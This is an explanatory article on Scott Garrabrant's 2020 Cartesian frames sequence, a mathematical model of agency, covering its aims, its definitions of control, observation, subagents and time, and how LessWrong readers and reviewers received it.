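# Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames: aims, results, reception and replacement by finite factored sets

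## What Cartesian frames were meant to do, and the basic definitions

Cartesian frames are a mathematical model of agency, or what it means for part of the world to have options and choose among them. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the model in twelve posts on the web forum LessWrong in October and November 2020. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for everything else, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options, one from each set. Most models of agency start with a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. Garrabrant treated that boundary as one of many ways to describe the same world, and tried to derive from the frame several things that other models assume, including inputs, outputs and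 the passage of time.

Cartesian frames belong to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they could reason well. MIRI made this field its focus in 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy projects between 2017 and 2020. *2020 updates and strategy* (MIRI, 2020) reported limited progress on those projects and named Cartesian frames as one of the institute's two most interesting pieces of public work that year. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner holds. Garrabrant stayed at MIRI until the end of June 2024, when the whole Agent Foundations team left to continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024).

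### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Garrabrant wanted to replace the cybernetic agent model, in which an agent sends an action to an environment, the environment sends back an observation, and the cycle repeats through a fixed channel. The best-known example is AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

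Abram Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what is wrong with this picture in *Embedded Agency* by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her decision is itself a fact about that world, her brain is too small to hold a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, and embedded agency is the problem of finding an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

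The problem arises even in trivial choices. Suppose an agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. If it reasons about itself as part of the world and knows that it will take the five, then the event "I take the ten" has probability zero, and the expected payoff given that event is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent that searches for proofs about its own behavior can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would yield nothing. That statement is true only because the agent does not take the ten.

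Hutter does not dispute the diagnosis. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's soul that steers a body from outside. They also examine the most direct repair, which is to give the agent a single prior over the entire history, including its own actions. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, this prior fails to learn an environment that only echoes each action back. They leave open whether the repaired agent would ever choose such a sequence. They view reflective AIXI, an older MIRI construction, more favorably. Its agent and environment share access to a special oracle, but the agent still needs unlimited computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, giving its agent joint beliefs about its own policy and its environment. Researchers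 were thus still working on the problem five years after Garrabrant's posts.

These are all attempts to design a better agent. Garrabrant instead proposed keeping the useful part of the dualist picture, but treating it as a way of describing the world rather than a fact about it.

### The aims

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant named two faults in the traditional models. The agent and environment are given from the start, with a simple, stable input-output relation between them. The models also use a single way of dividing the world into variables, with no means of switching to another division or level of detail. His aims follow from these complaints and are specific enough to check.

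1. Derive inputs, outputs and time from the structure of a frame, without putting them in by hand.
2. Place several agent–environment splits on one set of possible worlds, and state exactly how they relate.
3. Represent subagents, agents that form part of other agents. Game theory divides the world into players that do not overlap, so it has little room for them.
4. Move between detailed and coarse descriptions of the same world, and find out which features of agency survive the move.
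5. Supersede the cybernetic agent model.

With the first aim, Garrabrant hoped that derived notions would still apply in situations where assumed ones fail. If "input" is calculated from a situation, the theory can handle situations that have only roughly an input, or a strange one. Garrabrant mentions two agents that each try to decide by modeling what the other will do later, which makes it hard to say whose decision comes first.

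Garrabrant gave a concrete test for the fifth and last aim. He would count it a good outcome if a decent-sized group on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, came to use Cartesian frames as naturally as the cybernetic model. Unlike the first four aims, which theorems can go a long way toward settling, this one depends on what other researchers choose to use. He was also looking for collaborators, and he wrote that the new perspective mattered more to him than the mathematics that captured it.

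One could easily pass the first test by defining some relation and calling it "time". For the derivation to be worth much, the derived notions also have to agree with the ordinary ones in ordinary cases and give sensible results in odd ones.

Garrabrant summarized his method as applying "reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's", with a motivation like Hutter's. Judea Pearl's work on causality starts from a joint probability distribution, in effect a static table of the probability of each combination of facts, and uses patterns in the table to infer a diagram of what causes what. The objects from game theory are payoff tables. A game can be written in extensive form, as a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point, or in normal form, as a table with one row for each complete strategy of one player and one column for each complete strategy of the other.

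In one version of the ultimatum game, a proposer with twelve dollars offers a responder either six or three, and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The game tree shows that the responder moves second and knows the offer. The table has two columns for the offers and four rows for the responder's strategies (accept either, accept only the six, accept only the three, refuse both), but it doesn't mark the order of moves. Garrabrant wanted to know when one can recover the tree from the table by looking only at which cells hold the same outcome.

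Pearl begins with a list of variables, whereas Garrabrant wanted to begin with just a set of possible worlds and derive the variables too, or else work with several incompatible lists of variables at once. This difference matters for the later history of the idea.

A frame contains no utilities, and the theory covers what an agent could do, not what it will or should do. It also leaves out probability, as Garrabrant remarked the next year in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). According to the abstract of a later paper version, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), the most basic building block is that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions. That is a large assumption, because what it means for Emmy to choose, when her choice is already a fact about the world, was one of the hardest questions in *Embedded Agency*. The bare definition of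 a frame does not address that question, or how an agent can fit a model of the world inside a mind much smaller than the world. The definitions do address the parts of the problem that concern channels, boundaries and parts within parts.

The posts appeared over three weeks, from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* to *Time in Cartesian Frames*.

| | Date (2020) | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
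| 1 | 22 October | *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* | Definition of a frame, control and observation |
| 2 | 26 October | *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* | Joining two agents into one that can act as either |
| 3 | 28 October | *Biextensional Equivalence* | When two frames count as the same |
| 4 | 29 October | *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* | The first post's definitions in terms of maps between frames |
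| 5 | 30 October | *Functors and Coarse Worlds* | Detailed and coarse descriptions |
| 6 | 2 November | *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* | Agents within agents |
| 7 | 3 November | *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* | Joining two agents into a team |
| 8 | 5 November | *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* | Removing spurious environments from the joined frames |
| 9 | 6 November | *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* | An agent after a commitment, and an agent inside a larger one |
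| 10 | 9 November | *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing* | Ways to make subagents, and to move choices across the boundary |
| 11 | 10 November | *Eight Definitions of Observability* | Further definitions of what an agent can observe |
| 12 | 11 November | *Time in Cartesian Frames* | Agents that act repeatedly |

### A frame is a matrix

Let W be a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could go at some chosen level of detail. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each a in A and e in E to a world a·e in W.

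When the sets are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix in which the agent picks the row, the environment picks the column, and each cell contains the resulting world. The matrix looks like the normal form of a game, with worlds in place of payoffs. Swapping its rows and columns gives another frame, in which the original environment is the agent. Mathematicians already knew these frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant gave them a new name because his interpretation raises questions that mathematicians studying Chu spaces had no special reason to ask.

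Garrabrant describes the rows as possible ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as actions in the usual sense, so a row may stand for a single button press or for a policy that covers a lifetime. The same W can have many frames, each dividing the world into agent and environment differently. One frame might treat a sports team as the agent and the rest of the world as the environment, while another treats a single player as the agent and includes the teammates in the environment. "Cartesian" refers both to Descartes and to the Cartesian product A × E, the set of all pairs of options.

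If a function f maps each detailed world to a coarser one, applying f to every cell of a frame gives a frame over the coarser worlds. For example, if the worlds are outcomes of a game and f maps each one to what each player earned, the result is the game's payoff table.

### Control and observation, with an umbrella

Garrabrant uses properties of the world that the agent can force, instead of outputs. A property is a subset S of W containing the worlds where the property holds. The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, so that S comes true whatever the environment does. It can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S. It *controls* S if it can do both. There is then no need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, since either can be a property of the world and the agent may control both.

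Instead of inputs, he uses properties on which the agent can condition its choices. The agent can *observe* S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a (possibly a₀ or a₁) that agrees with a₀ wherever a leads to a world in S and with a₁ wherever a leads to a world outside S. This means that for any two options, the agent also has the option "the first if S, otherwise the second".

The introductory post tries these definitions on an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella. In the simplest version the agent chooses blind.

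| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

The first letter of each world shows whether the agent has an umbrella, and the second shows the weather. The agent controls exactly two properties, {ur, us} (having an umbrella) and {nr, ns} (not having one). It observes only the two trivial properties, the empty set and all of W. To observe rain, it would need a row with the entries ur and ns, which the frame lacks.

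Now let the agent look out of the window first.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us |

Rain, {ur, nr}, is now observable, and so is sun, {us, ns}. The agent also controls two more properties than before: {ur, ns}, where its umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, where it doesn't. The two new rows can be seen as policies built from the two old ones, but Garrabrant replies that one could equally call "match the weather" and "mismatch it" the basic options and build "always carry" from those. The matrix is the same either way, so there is no need to choose which options are basic. So far the derived inputs and outputs agree with common sense.

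The last version adds a third column for a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born. Every cell in that column holds the same world, m. The agent now controls nothing, because every row contains m, so any property it can ensure must contain m and any property it can prevent must not. It can still ensure weaker properties, such as {ur, us, m}, "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". Garrabrant notes that one could count ensurable properties as the outputs instead, which avoids the conclusion that an agent whose existence depends on luck has no outputs.

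Rain and sun remain observable. More strangely, so does {m}, the meteor, which means the agent can "observe" an event in which it never exists. For {m} to be observable, there must be, for any two rows, a row that matches the first if the meteor strikes and the second if it does not. The second row itself meets this condition, because it already matches the first in the meteor column.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with a powerless bystander, an agent with one row and a column for each of the four umbrella worlds. It observes every property and controls none. Merging the original agent with its environment gives an agent with four rows and one column, which controls every nontrivial property and observes none of them. Garrabrant concedes that this may look backwards. He answers that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its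 choice on, and that an agent with only one option already has every conditional policy that could be built from its options.

The answer is consistent, but it makes observation depend on which rows the matrix contains, rather than on knowledge or contact with a source of information. Adding a row can therefore remove an agent's ability to observe something. An agent whose only option is to carry the umbrella observes rain. If it can also leave the umbrella at home, it is the blind agent again, which does not observe rain. It regains the ability to observe rain only when the two conditional rows are added.

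The definition also does not distinguish sense data from the conclusions that follow from them. If an agent observes two properties, then it also observes their union, intersection and complements.

### Nothing is both controllable and observable

The first theorem of the sequence is that no property is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

Suppose S were both, and fix any column e. The agent can prevent S, so some row a₀ has a₀·e outside S. It can also ensure S, so some row a₁ has a₁·e inside S. Since S is observable, there is a row a that means "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If a·e is in S, it equals a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it equals a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible.

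The contradiction has the same structure as the liar paradox, because the agent would make S false exactly when S is true. Enlarging the agent would not help, since the missing row cannot exist. The condition on the environment rules out matrices with rows but no columns, which satisfy every such definition vacuously.

The argument needs only one column in which the agent could make S either true or false, so it also shows that if S is observable, every column must lie wholly inside S or wholly outside it. The environment alone then determines whether S holds. The converse fails: in the blind umbrella frame, the environment determines the weather, but the agent cannot observe it because the frame lacks conditional rows. A companion result is that any property an agent can both observe and ensure must be inevitable, meaning true in every cell of the matrix.

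The result of the column test depends on what the worlds record. In the ultimatum game with the responder as the agent, if a world records both the offer and the reply, the offer is observable, as it should be. If a world records only the payoffs, the responder observes nothing. Refusal leaves both players with nothing whatever the offer, so the same world appears in both columns, and no property can hold throughout one column and fail throughout the other. The game tree shows that the responder knows the offer, but applying this definition to the payoff table does not reveal it.

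Garrabrant read the theorem as a hint about time. What an agent can observe must already be settled independently of its choice, while what it controls still depends on that choice. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he wrote that the facts an agent observes must in some sense come "before" the facts it controls. The definitions do not assume any notion of time, so if his reading holds up, it is the sort of derivation the first aim called for.

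This is only a hint so far, and Garrabrant presented it as one. The bystander observes every event, next year's as well as last year's, so "observable" cannot simply mean "earlier". A single frame also has only one before and one after. If the rows are plans for a whole calendar year, the observables include only what the agent can use on the first of January, and the definitions so far cannot express what it learns in March. Garrabrant left that to the twelfth post, since it requires subagents.

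## What the sequence proved about subagents, observation and time

To say that one agent is part of another, one needs a way to compare two frames over the same set of worlds. Garrabrant compares them with *morphisms*, the standard maps between Chu spaces. A morphism from a frame C = (A, E, ·) to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

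Here g translates C's options into D's, and h translates D's environments into C's. The equation means that an option of C paired with a translated environment produces the same world as the translated option paired with the original environment. If a morphism exists, C's agent can stand in for D's, because every option C's agent has corresponds to one of D's.

The paper version, *Cartesian Frames*, describes a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather. A morphism runs from the frame with two roads to the frame with three, matching each road and each kind of weather with itself. No morphism runs the other way, because the smaller frame does not contain a 6.

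Two rows with identical entries represent the same choice, as do two identical columns. Garrabrant calls two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if deleting all duplicate rows and columns leaves the same matrix, up to relabeling. From here on, "equivalent" means biextensionally equivalent.

### Joining two agents

The sum C ⊕ D is an agent that can act as either C or D, so it has the options of both. Its environments are pairs (e, f), where e determines what happens if the agent uses one of C's options and f determines what happens if it uses one of D's.

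Garrabrant tried this on a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice gets 2 if she and Bob both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does, and 1 if neither does. If Alice commits to cooperating, her frame is the single row (2, 0), with one column for each of Bob's moves. If she commits to defecting, it is (3, 1). The sum of these two frames has four columns, while Alice's frame before she commits has only two. In the extra columns Bob copies Alice's move or does the opposite, although he cannot see it.

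To fix this, Garrabrant defined a *sub-sum*, which deletes columns from the sum but must leave each original agent, taken alone, with a frame equivalent to its old one. Seven of the sixteen ways to keep or delete the four columns meet this requirement. One is the ordinary dilemma, and another keeps only the two columns in which Bob reacts to Alice's move. The requirement rules out deleting too much, but the modeler still has to choose the version that fits the situation.

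Sums can also control more than their parts. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant 2020) originally claimed that a sum controls exactly the properties that at least one part controls, and the reader Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample. The two committed Alices are another counterexample. Each has a single row and so controls nothing, but their sum controls whether Alice cooperates.

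The tensor C ⊗ D represents two agents working as a team. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". Alice's frame is shown below, and Bob's is the same with the names swapped.

| | Bob presses | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice does not | pressed | not pressed |

The team's options are pairs, one option for Alice and one for Bob. Its environments are harder to define, because Alice's environment contains Bob and Bob's contains Alice. According to *Cartesian frames definitions*, a list of the sequence's definitions on LessWrong, a team environment is a morphism from Alice's frame to a version of Bob's with options and environments swapped. It consists of a function g that assigns one of Bob's environments to each of Alice's options, and a function h that assigns one of Alice's environments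 to each of Bob's options. For every pair of options, the two frames must give the same world.

There are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, so there are sixteen candidate pairs. If Alice presses and Bob does not, Alice's frame gives "pressed". Bob's frame must give the same, so g must send "Alice presses" to the column where she presses. By the same argument, h must send "Bob presses" to the column where he presses. If neither presses, the frames agree only when g and h both give a column where the other person presses, or both give a column where the other person does not, which leaves two environments.

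| | nobody else presses | pressed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| both press | pressed | pressed |
| only Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| only Bob presses | pressed | pressed |
| neither presses | not pressed | pressed |

If Alice and Bob are alone, the right-hand column is spurious. Removing it gives the team control of the button, although neither member has control alone. If the column is kept, the team cannot prevent "pressed" and so controls nothing.

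A *sub-tensor* deletes columns from the tensor under a condition like the one for sub-sums. Moving Bob back into the environment must give a frame equivalent to Alice's original one, and moving Alice back must give one equivalent to Bob's. Deleting the spurious column passes this test. Deleting the other column fails, because the world "not pressed" disappears. Keeping both columns also passes, since the spurious one only adds duplicates to each player's frame. The button game therefore has two sub-tensors, and the definition allows the spurious environment to be removed but does not require it. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, explained in his Alignment Newsletter that the definition could hardly require this, because Alice's and Bob's frames are also consistent with a third person, Charlie, who might press the button. If the worlds recorded who pressed, the tensor would have only one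 environment and the problem would not arise.

Some agents cannot form a team. If Alice and Bob each had complete control of the same switch, their tensor would have no environments, because she could choose to turn it on while he chose to turn it off, and no world fits both choices.

### Agents inside agents

The definition of a subagent uses a frame called ⊥, which has one column and whose options are the worlds themselves, so its agent picks the world directly. A morphism from C to ⊥ is determined by a choice of column e of C, because by the equation, g must then send each option a to the world a·e.

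C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning it is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. In other words, for any environment C might face, C's choice must first fix an option for D, which an environment of D then turns into a world.

Alice passes this test with the two-person team as D. If Bob does not press, her choice fixes the team's option as "only Alice presses" or "neither presses". If Bob does press, her choice fixes it as "both press" or "only Bob presses". The team has only one environment, so its option determines the outcome. The team is not a subagent of Alice, because it can guarantee "not pressed" and she cannot.

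An equivalent definition is closer to the ordinary idea of a team. C is a subagent of D if there is a frame Z whose worlds are D's options, and C is equivalent to the frame formed by playing Z first and then letting D's environment respond. If D is a football team and C is one player, then in Z the player is the agent, the teammates are the environment, and their combined choices determine the team's behavior. This construction is possible because any set can serve as a frame's worlds, including another frame's options.

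The subagent relation is broader than the everyday word, though. Every agent is a subagent of ⊥. The powerless bystander, with one row and a column for every world, is a subagent of any agent whose matrix contains every world. This holds because each world w appears in some cell of that agent's matrix, and the bystander's only option can be mapped to that cell's row.

Garrabrant distinguished two kinds of subagent. An *additive* subagent has the same environment as the larger agent but fewer options, as if the larger agent had made a commitment. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, who could have promised never to take the country road. A *multiplicative* subagent is a member of a team, as Alice is. The team chooses a pair (x, y), the subagent chooses only x, and y becomes part of the subagent's environment.

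*Cartesian Frames* proves in its decomposition theorem that C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of D. The short proof deletes every option of D that never appears in the frame Z from the team definition. This deletion is a commitment by D, and C is a member of the team that remains.

One way to produce a multiplicative subagent is *externalizing*, which moves part of an agent's choice into its environment. In Shah's example, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. Suppose she has two recipes and three restaurants, so five options in all. If the choice between cooking and eating out is externalized, the environment makes it, and the remaining agent chooses both a recipe for one case and a restaurant for the other, which gives it six options. The reverse operation, *internalizing*, moves a choice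 from the environment into the agent.

*Cartesian frames definitions* lists five equivalent definitions of an additive subagent and six of a multiplicative one. Having so many equivalent definitions is some evidence that Garrabrant's two notions are natural. It is weaker evidence that they match what people mean by "part of an agent", as the bystander example shows.

### Other ways to define observation

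Garrabrant gave eight definitions of observation, including the one based on conditional options, and proved them equivalent for agents with at least one option. Three of the other seven highlight different aspects of observing a property S.

One definition of observability, based on assumption, uses two copies of the frame. The first keeps only the columns that lie wholly inside S, and the second keeps only those wholly outside it. The definition then combines the copies so that the agent chooses an option for each and the environment chooses which copy applies. S is observable if the result is equivalent to the original frame. An agent that observes S could have made one plan for S and a separate plan for its absence.

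Under another definition, S is observable if the frame is equivalent to the tensor of two agents acting as a team, one powerless outside S and the other powerless inside it. An agent is powerless outside S if, whenever the world ends up outside S, no other choice by that agent would have changed anything. The umbrella agent with a window, for example, can be replaced by a team in which one member's choices matter only in rain and the other's only in sun.

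Under the third definition, S is observable if internalizing S and then externalizing it gives back an equivalent frame. Internalizing S lets the agent decide whether S holds. Externalizing S removes that control but still lets the agent's other choices depend on S in any way. Rain is not observable for the blind umbrella agent, because the two operations turn it into the agent with a window, whose frame is not equivalent.

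Garrabrant called the first of these views *updateful* and the team view *updateless*, terms from decision theory. An updateful agent that sees rain treats the sunny worlds as no longer existing, while an updateless agent still considers them and becomes the part of itself whose choices affect only the rainy ones. The two views are equivalent when the agent observes S. Garrabrant preferred the updateless view because he expected it to extend better to approximate observation. If an agent observes rain imperfectly, one can still picture a member of the team whose choices have only a very small effect in sunny worlds. However, the definitions provide no way to measure a small effect, so this was a reason to pursue the updateless approach and not yet a result.

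### Detailed and coarse worlds

Moving to a coarser description does not change whether an agent controls a property that both descriptions can express, because a row lies inside the coarse property exactly when the original row lies inside the corresponding detailed one. But the coarser description may express fewer properties. In Shah's example, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or do not. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere controls nothing if worlds are described only as hot, neutral or cool, but it controls the trapping if the description separately records whether sunlight was trapped and whether the ice melted.

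Observation is less stable, because a coarse description of the worlds can create observations that the detailed one lacks. If an agent observes a property in the detailed worlds, it still observes that property in any coarse description that can express it, because it keeps the same conditional options. In a simple version of Garrabrant's prime detector example, an agent must call a number prime or composite, and the worlds include its machine's temperature. The agent can say "prime" or "composite" without calculating, which leaves the machine cold, or it can calculate and then answer rightly or wrongly, which heats the machine. To observe whether the number is prime, it would need an option that matches "say prime, cold" for primes and "say composite, cold" for composites. It has no such option, because always answering correctly requires calculating. Without temperature in the description,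 the agent's four options are exactly the four possible policies, so primality is observable.

This makes sense for an embedded agent, which must do something physical to gain knowledge. It also means that what an agent observes is defined only relative to a level of description. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant wondered whether the observations gained by coarsening were the same kind as those an agent gains over time. A reader replied with a small result that suggests they are not. Externalizing part of the agent's choice leaves the same set of worlds in the matrix, whereas coarsening away the temperature removes some. No amount of externalizing can therefore turn the detailed prime detector into the coarse one.

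### Time as a trade of control for observation

If Alice plays white in a game of chess and her options are complete strategies, Bob's first move is not observable in her frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it. But she can use it when she chooses her second move. Garrabrant's solution is to externalize her first move, which makes it part of the environment. The remaining agent is Alice from her second move onward, and this agent does observe Bob's first move. Externalizing her second move as well gives an agent that observes Bob's first two moves but no longer controls Alice's first two.

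*Time in Cartesian Frames* works through a smaller case. Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Yosef has eight strategies, because he has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four ways to make the third depend on the second. Externalizing the first digit gives him sixteen, because the third digit can then depend on both earlier ones. He no longer controls the first digit, but he has more options, and the second digit has become observable.

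The general theorem concerns a sequence of partitions of the worlds, each finer than the one before. Each partition can represent a point in time by grouping together the histories that agree up to then. Externalizing the partitions in turn gives a sequence of agents, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. Along this sequence, the set of controllable properties never grows, and the set of observable properties never shrinks. Garrabrant compared time to a ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world in exchange for the ability to condition on it.

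This confirms part of the hint in the first post, where the theorem that nothing is both controllable and observable suggested that observed facts come "before" controlled ones. But the modeler has to supply the sequence of partitions. The proof requires only that each partition refine the last, so the theorem also holds if one runs through Yosef and Zoe's digits backward, starting with the third. An agent therefore loses control and gains observations as time passes, but this pattern alone doesn't identify which sequence is time. Garrabrant seems to have been aware of this problem. In another comment he proposed looking at all pairs of partitions such that some subagent could choose one while observing the other. He thought the limit of this trade-off, where an agent can't choose in more detail without observing less, looked "a lot like time". He didn't develop the idea, and wrote that he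 had only touched the surface of the subject.

### Which aims the theorems met

*Cartesian Frames* fully meets its second and third aims, which are to relate different agent–environment splits exactly and to represent agents within agents. It does both with morphisms and the subagent relation, which apply to any frames over the same worlds. It also handles the fourth aim, moving between levels of description, well. An agent keeps its control over any property that can still be stated at the new level, and what it can observe may increase. The sequence only partly meets its first aim, because it derives inputs and outputs from the matrix alone but needs a sequence of partitions from outside the matrix to represent time.

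These notions were derived for cases where inputs are only roughly inputs, but the theorems do not help much there. Observability is all or nothing, and a single missing conditional option rules it out. Suppose a driver reads a forecast that is right on ninety-nine days out of a hundred. She observes the forecast but does not observe the weather at all, because the frame includes columns in which the forecast is wrong and gives them no less weight than the others. A definition of "almost observes" would need to give those columns less weight. *Cartesian Frames* lists probabilities over environments as future work, along with utilities.

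In the comments on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant raised a harder problem, connecting frames with *logical uncertainty*, and called it "a major open problem". Logical uncertainty is doubt about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as whether a large number is prime. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, most of which never come about. When the doubt is about mathematics, the unrealized alternatives are also contradictory, and it is unclear what it would mean to include them.

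The theory also has no test for which frames should count as agents. Any matrix of worlds qualifies, and swapping its rows and columns gives an equally valid frame in which the environment is the agent. Shah chose the atmosphere as an example because nobody should model it as an agent, yet the definitions still apply to it. He advised readers to use a frame once they have decided to treat part of the world as making choices, and warned them not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

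## What readers, reviewers and other researchers made of it

Shah gave that warning in an otherwise favorable review. His newsletter, which summarizes AI safety research, covered the whole sequence on 2 December 2020, three weeks after the last post. He wrote that people in the field had long argued about where to draw the line around an agent, and that nobody had offered a nice formalization until Garrabrant did. He especially liked being able to compare different ways of drawing the line.

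Shah also thought the sequence had made real progress on understanding observation. He already liked the view that to observe something is to be able to change one's decisions because of it. The requirement that the environment have all the control over an observable property was new to him, though he added that this phrasing was his own and that Garrabrant might not accept it. He gave the example of a neural network. If one thinks of the network as choosing its parameters, it observes its input, because the right parameters can make its output depend on the input in any way.

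This is only roughly true of real networks. A network of fixed size cannot compute every function of a large input, so for many properties of the input it will lack some conditional option and, strictly speaking, fail the test. Shah called the criterion "very black-or-white" for this reason.

Shah judges foundational theories partly by whether he can explain their main results without difficult notation, and the sequence did very well by this standard. He skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct arguments he found convincing for many of the theorems. His summary leaves out the category theory and calls a morphism an "interface". However, he found the general definition of a subagent so unintuitive that he omitted it and explained only the two special kinds, the member of a team and the agent that remains after a commitment. Representing subagents was one of Garrabrant's main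 aims, so it counts against the sequence that a sympathetic expert could not put the central definition into plain words.

He also pointed out that frames do not apply directly to a world of deterministic physical laws, because they describe how agency looks from the inside.

### Whether frames need coarse worlds

One reader objected that a frame is interesting only over a coarse model of the world. A precise result supports this objection. If the worlds record everything, including which options the agent and the environment chose, then no world appears twice in the matrix. An agent with two or more options can then observe only trivial properties, those that hold in every cell or in none. To observe anything else, it would need a row that matches one option in some columns and another option in the rest, but no two rows have a world in common.

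The umbrella agent with a window illustrates the problem. It counts as observing rain because the world "umbrella, rain" appears both in the row for always carrying the umbrella and in the row for carrying it only if it rains. If the worlds also recorded which policy the agent followed, these would be two different worlds, and the agent would no longer count as observing rain, even though it looks out of the same window.

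Garrabrant had built coarse descriptions into the theory from the start. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes three things as basic: the agent's ability to choose freely, the ways its choices can correspond to histories of the world, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in a coarse model. The objection is therefore correct, but it mostly restates the third item. It does show how important that item is, because the modeler has to decide which differences between worlds to ignore, and without that decision the derived notion of an input is nearly empty.

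### Attention on LessWrong

MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the sequence as a framework that Garrabrant had found valuable for thinking about agency. Garrabrant gave an online talk about it on 25 October. Ben Pace, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, curated the first post, selecting it for promotion to the site's readers.

The first post received 155 karma, the site's running total of readers' votes, and 32 comments. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, the sixth post, received 53 karma and 6 comments. Shah's newsletter issue, which left out the proofs, also received 53 karma.

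These numbers are a rough measure of the reception. Votes from established users count for more, so 155 points does not mean 155 readers, and some people may have voted for the first post because the idea interested them, without having a view on the theorems. A thread from the same month that collected "beautiful, rationalist artworks" also had 155 points. The drop after the first post may mean that many people liked the introduction and few followed the mathematics, but later parts of a series tend to lose readers whatever their quality.

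The comments are better evidence, because some of them required work. One reader tried to rederive most of the properties using only the rows and columns of the matrix. Another offered to host a group reading of the sequence on a Discord server. Kumar's counterexample about sums and the small result about the prime detector also came from readers, so at least a few people followed the sequence closely enough to correct or extend it.

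### The 2020 Review

In LessWrong's yearly review, users vote on which posts from the previous calendar year mattered. Users nominated 400 posts from 2020, and a post needed at least one written review to enter the final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 121 posts met this requirement, and 211 users cast 2,877 votes on them, or about 24 votes per post.

According to the final-voting post of the *2020 Review*, each voter had 500 points to allocate. A score of 1 meant roughly that a post was good and used 1 point, a score of 4 meant that it was quite important and used 10, and a score of 9 meant that it was extremely important and used 45. A voter could give eleven 9s and have 5 points left. If a voter exceeded 500 points, all their votes were scaled down.

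*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* needed at least one review to reach the final vote, and it received only one, from Pace. Garrabrant did not review it himself, although other authors reassessed their own work. *Reviews 2020*, a list on the Alignment Forum, includes two reviews of the opening post on infra-Bayesianism, the other project that MIRI had singled out that year. In one, the post's author still endorsed it and described the research as continually fruitful. In the other, a reader called that sequence their favorite agent foundations work of 2020, "without actually understanding it".

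In *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review*, Pace argued for fifteen posts that he called controversial because he valued them more than other voters did, not because anyone had attacked them. He set the cutoff at the top 43 posts in the preliminary vote, which he calculated would fill about as many words as the previous year's printed collection.

The post gave Pace a way of thinking about his own life. He wrote that it formalized having more or less agency in terms of which facts about the world one can force to be true. The more he treated constraints as things he could fight to change, rather than as fixed, the more agency he had. He also admitted that he "didn't get the idea at all" the first few times he read the mathematics, and that it made sense only after he had seen some examples and thought about them. He had forgotten the core ideas by the time of the preliminary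 vote, and on reflection he raised his score to 9. He found the formal work valuable and impressive, but said he raised his score mainly because the post captured something philosophically important.

Pace's praise is sincere, but it is for a small part of the theory. He describes *ensuring*, which the first post defines in a sentence and which needs none of the later theory. He also applies the idea more broadly than the theory does. In a frame, an agent's power depends on the options it has, whereas Pace was writing about options that a person has but fails to notice. Representing that difference would take two matrices for the same person, one with the overlooked options as rows and one without them.

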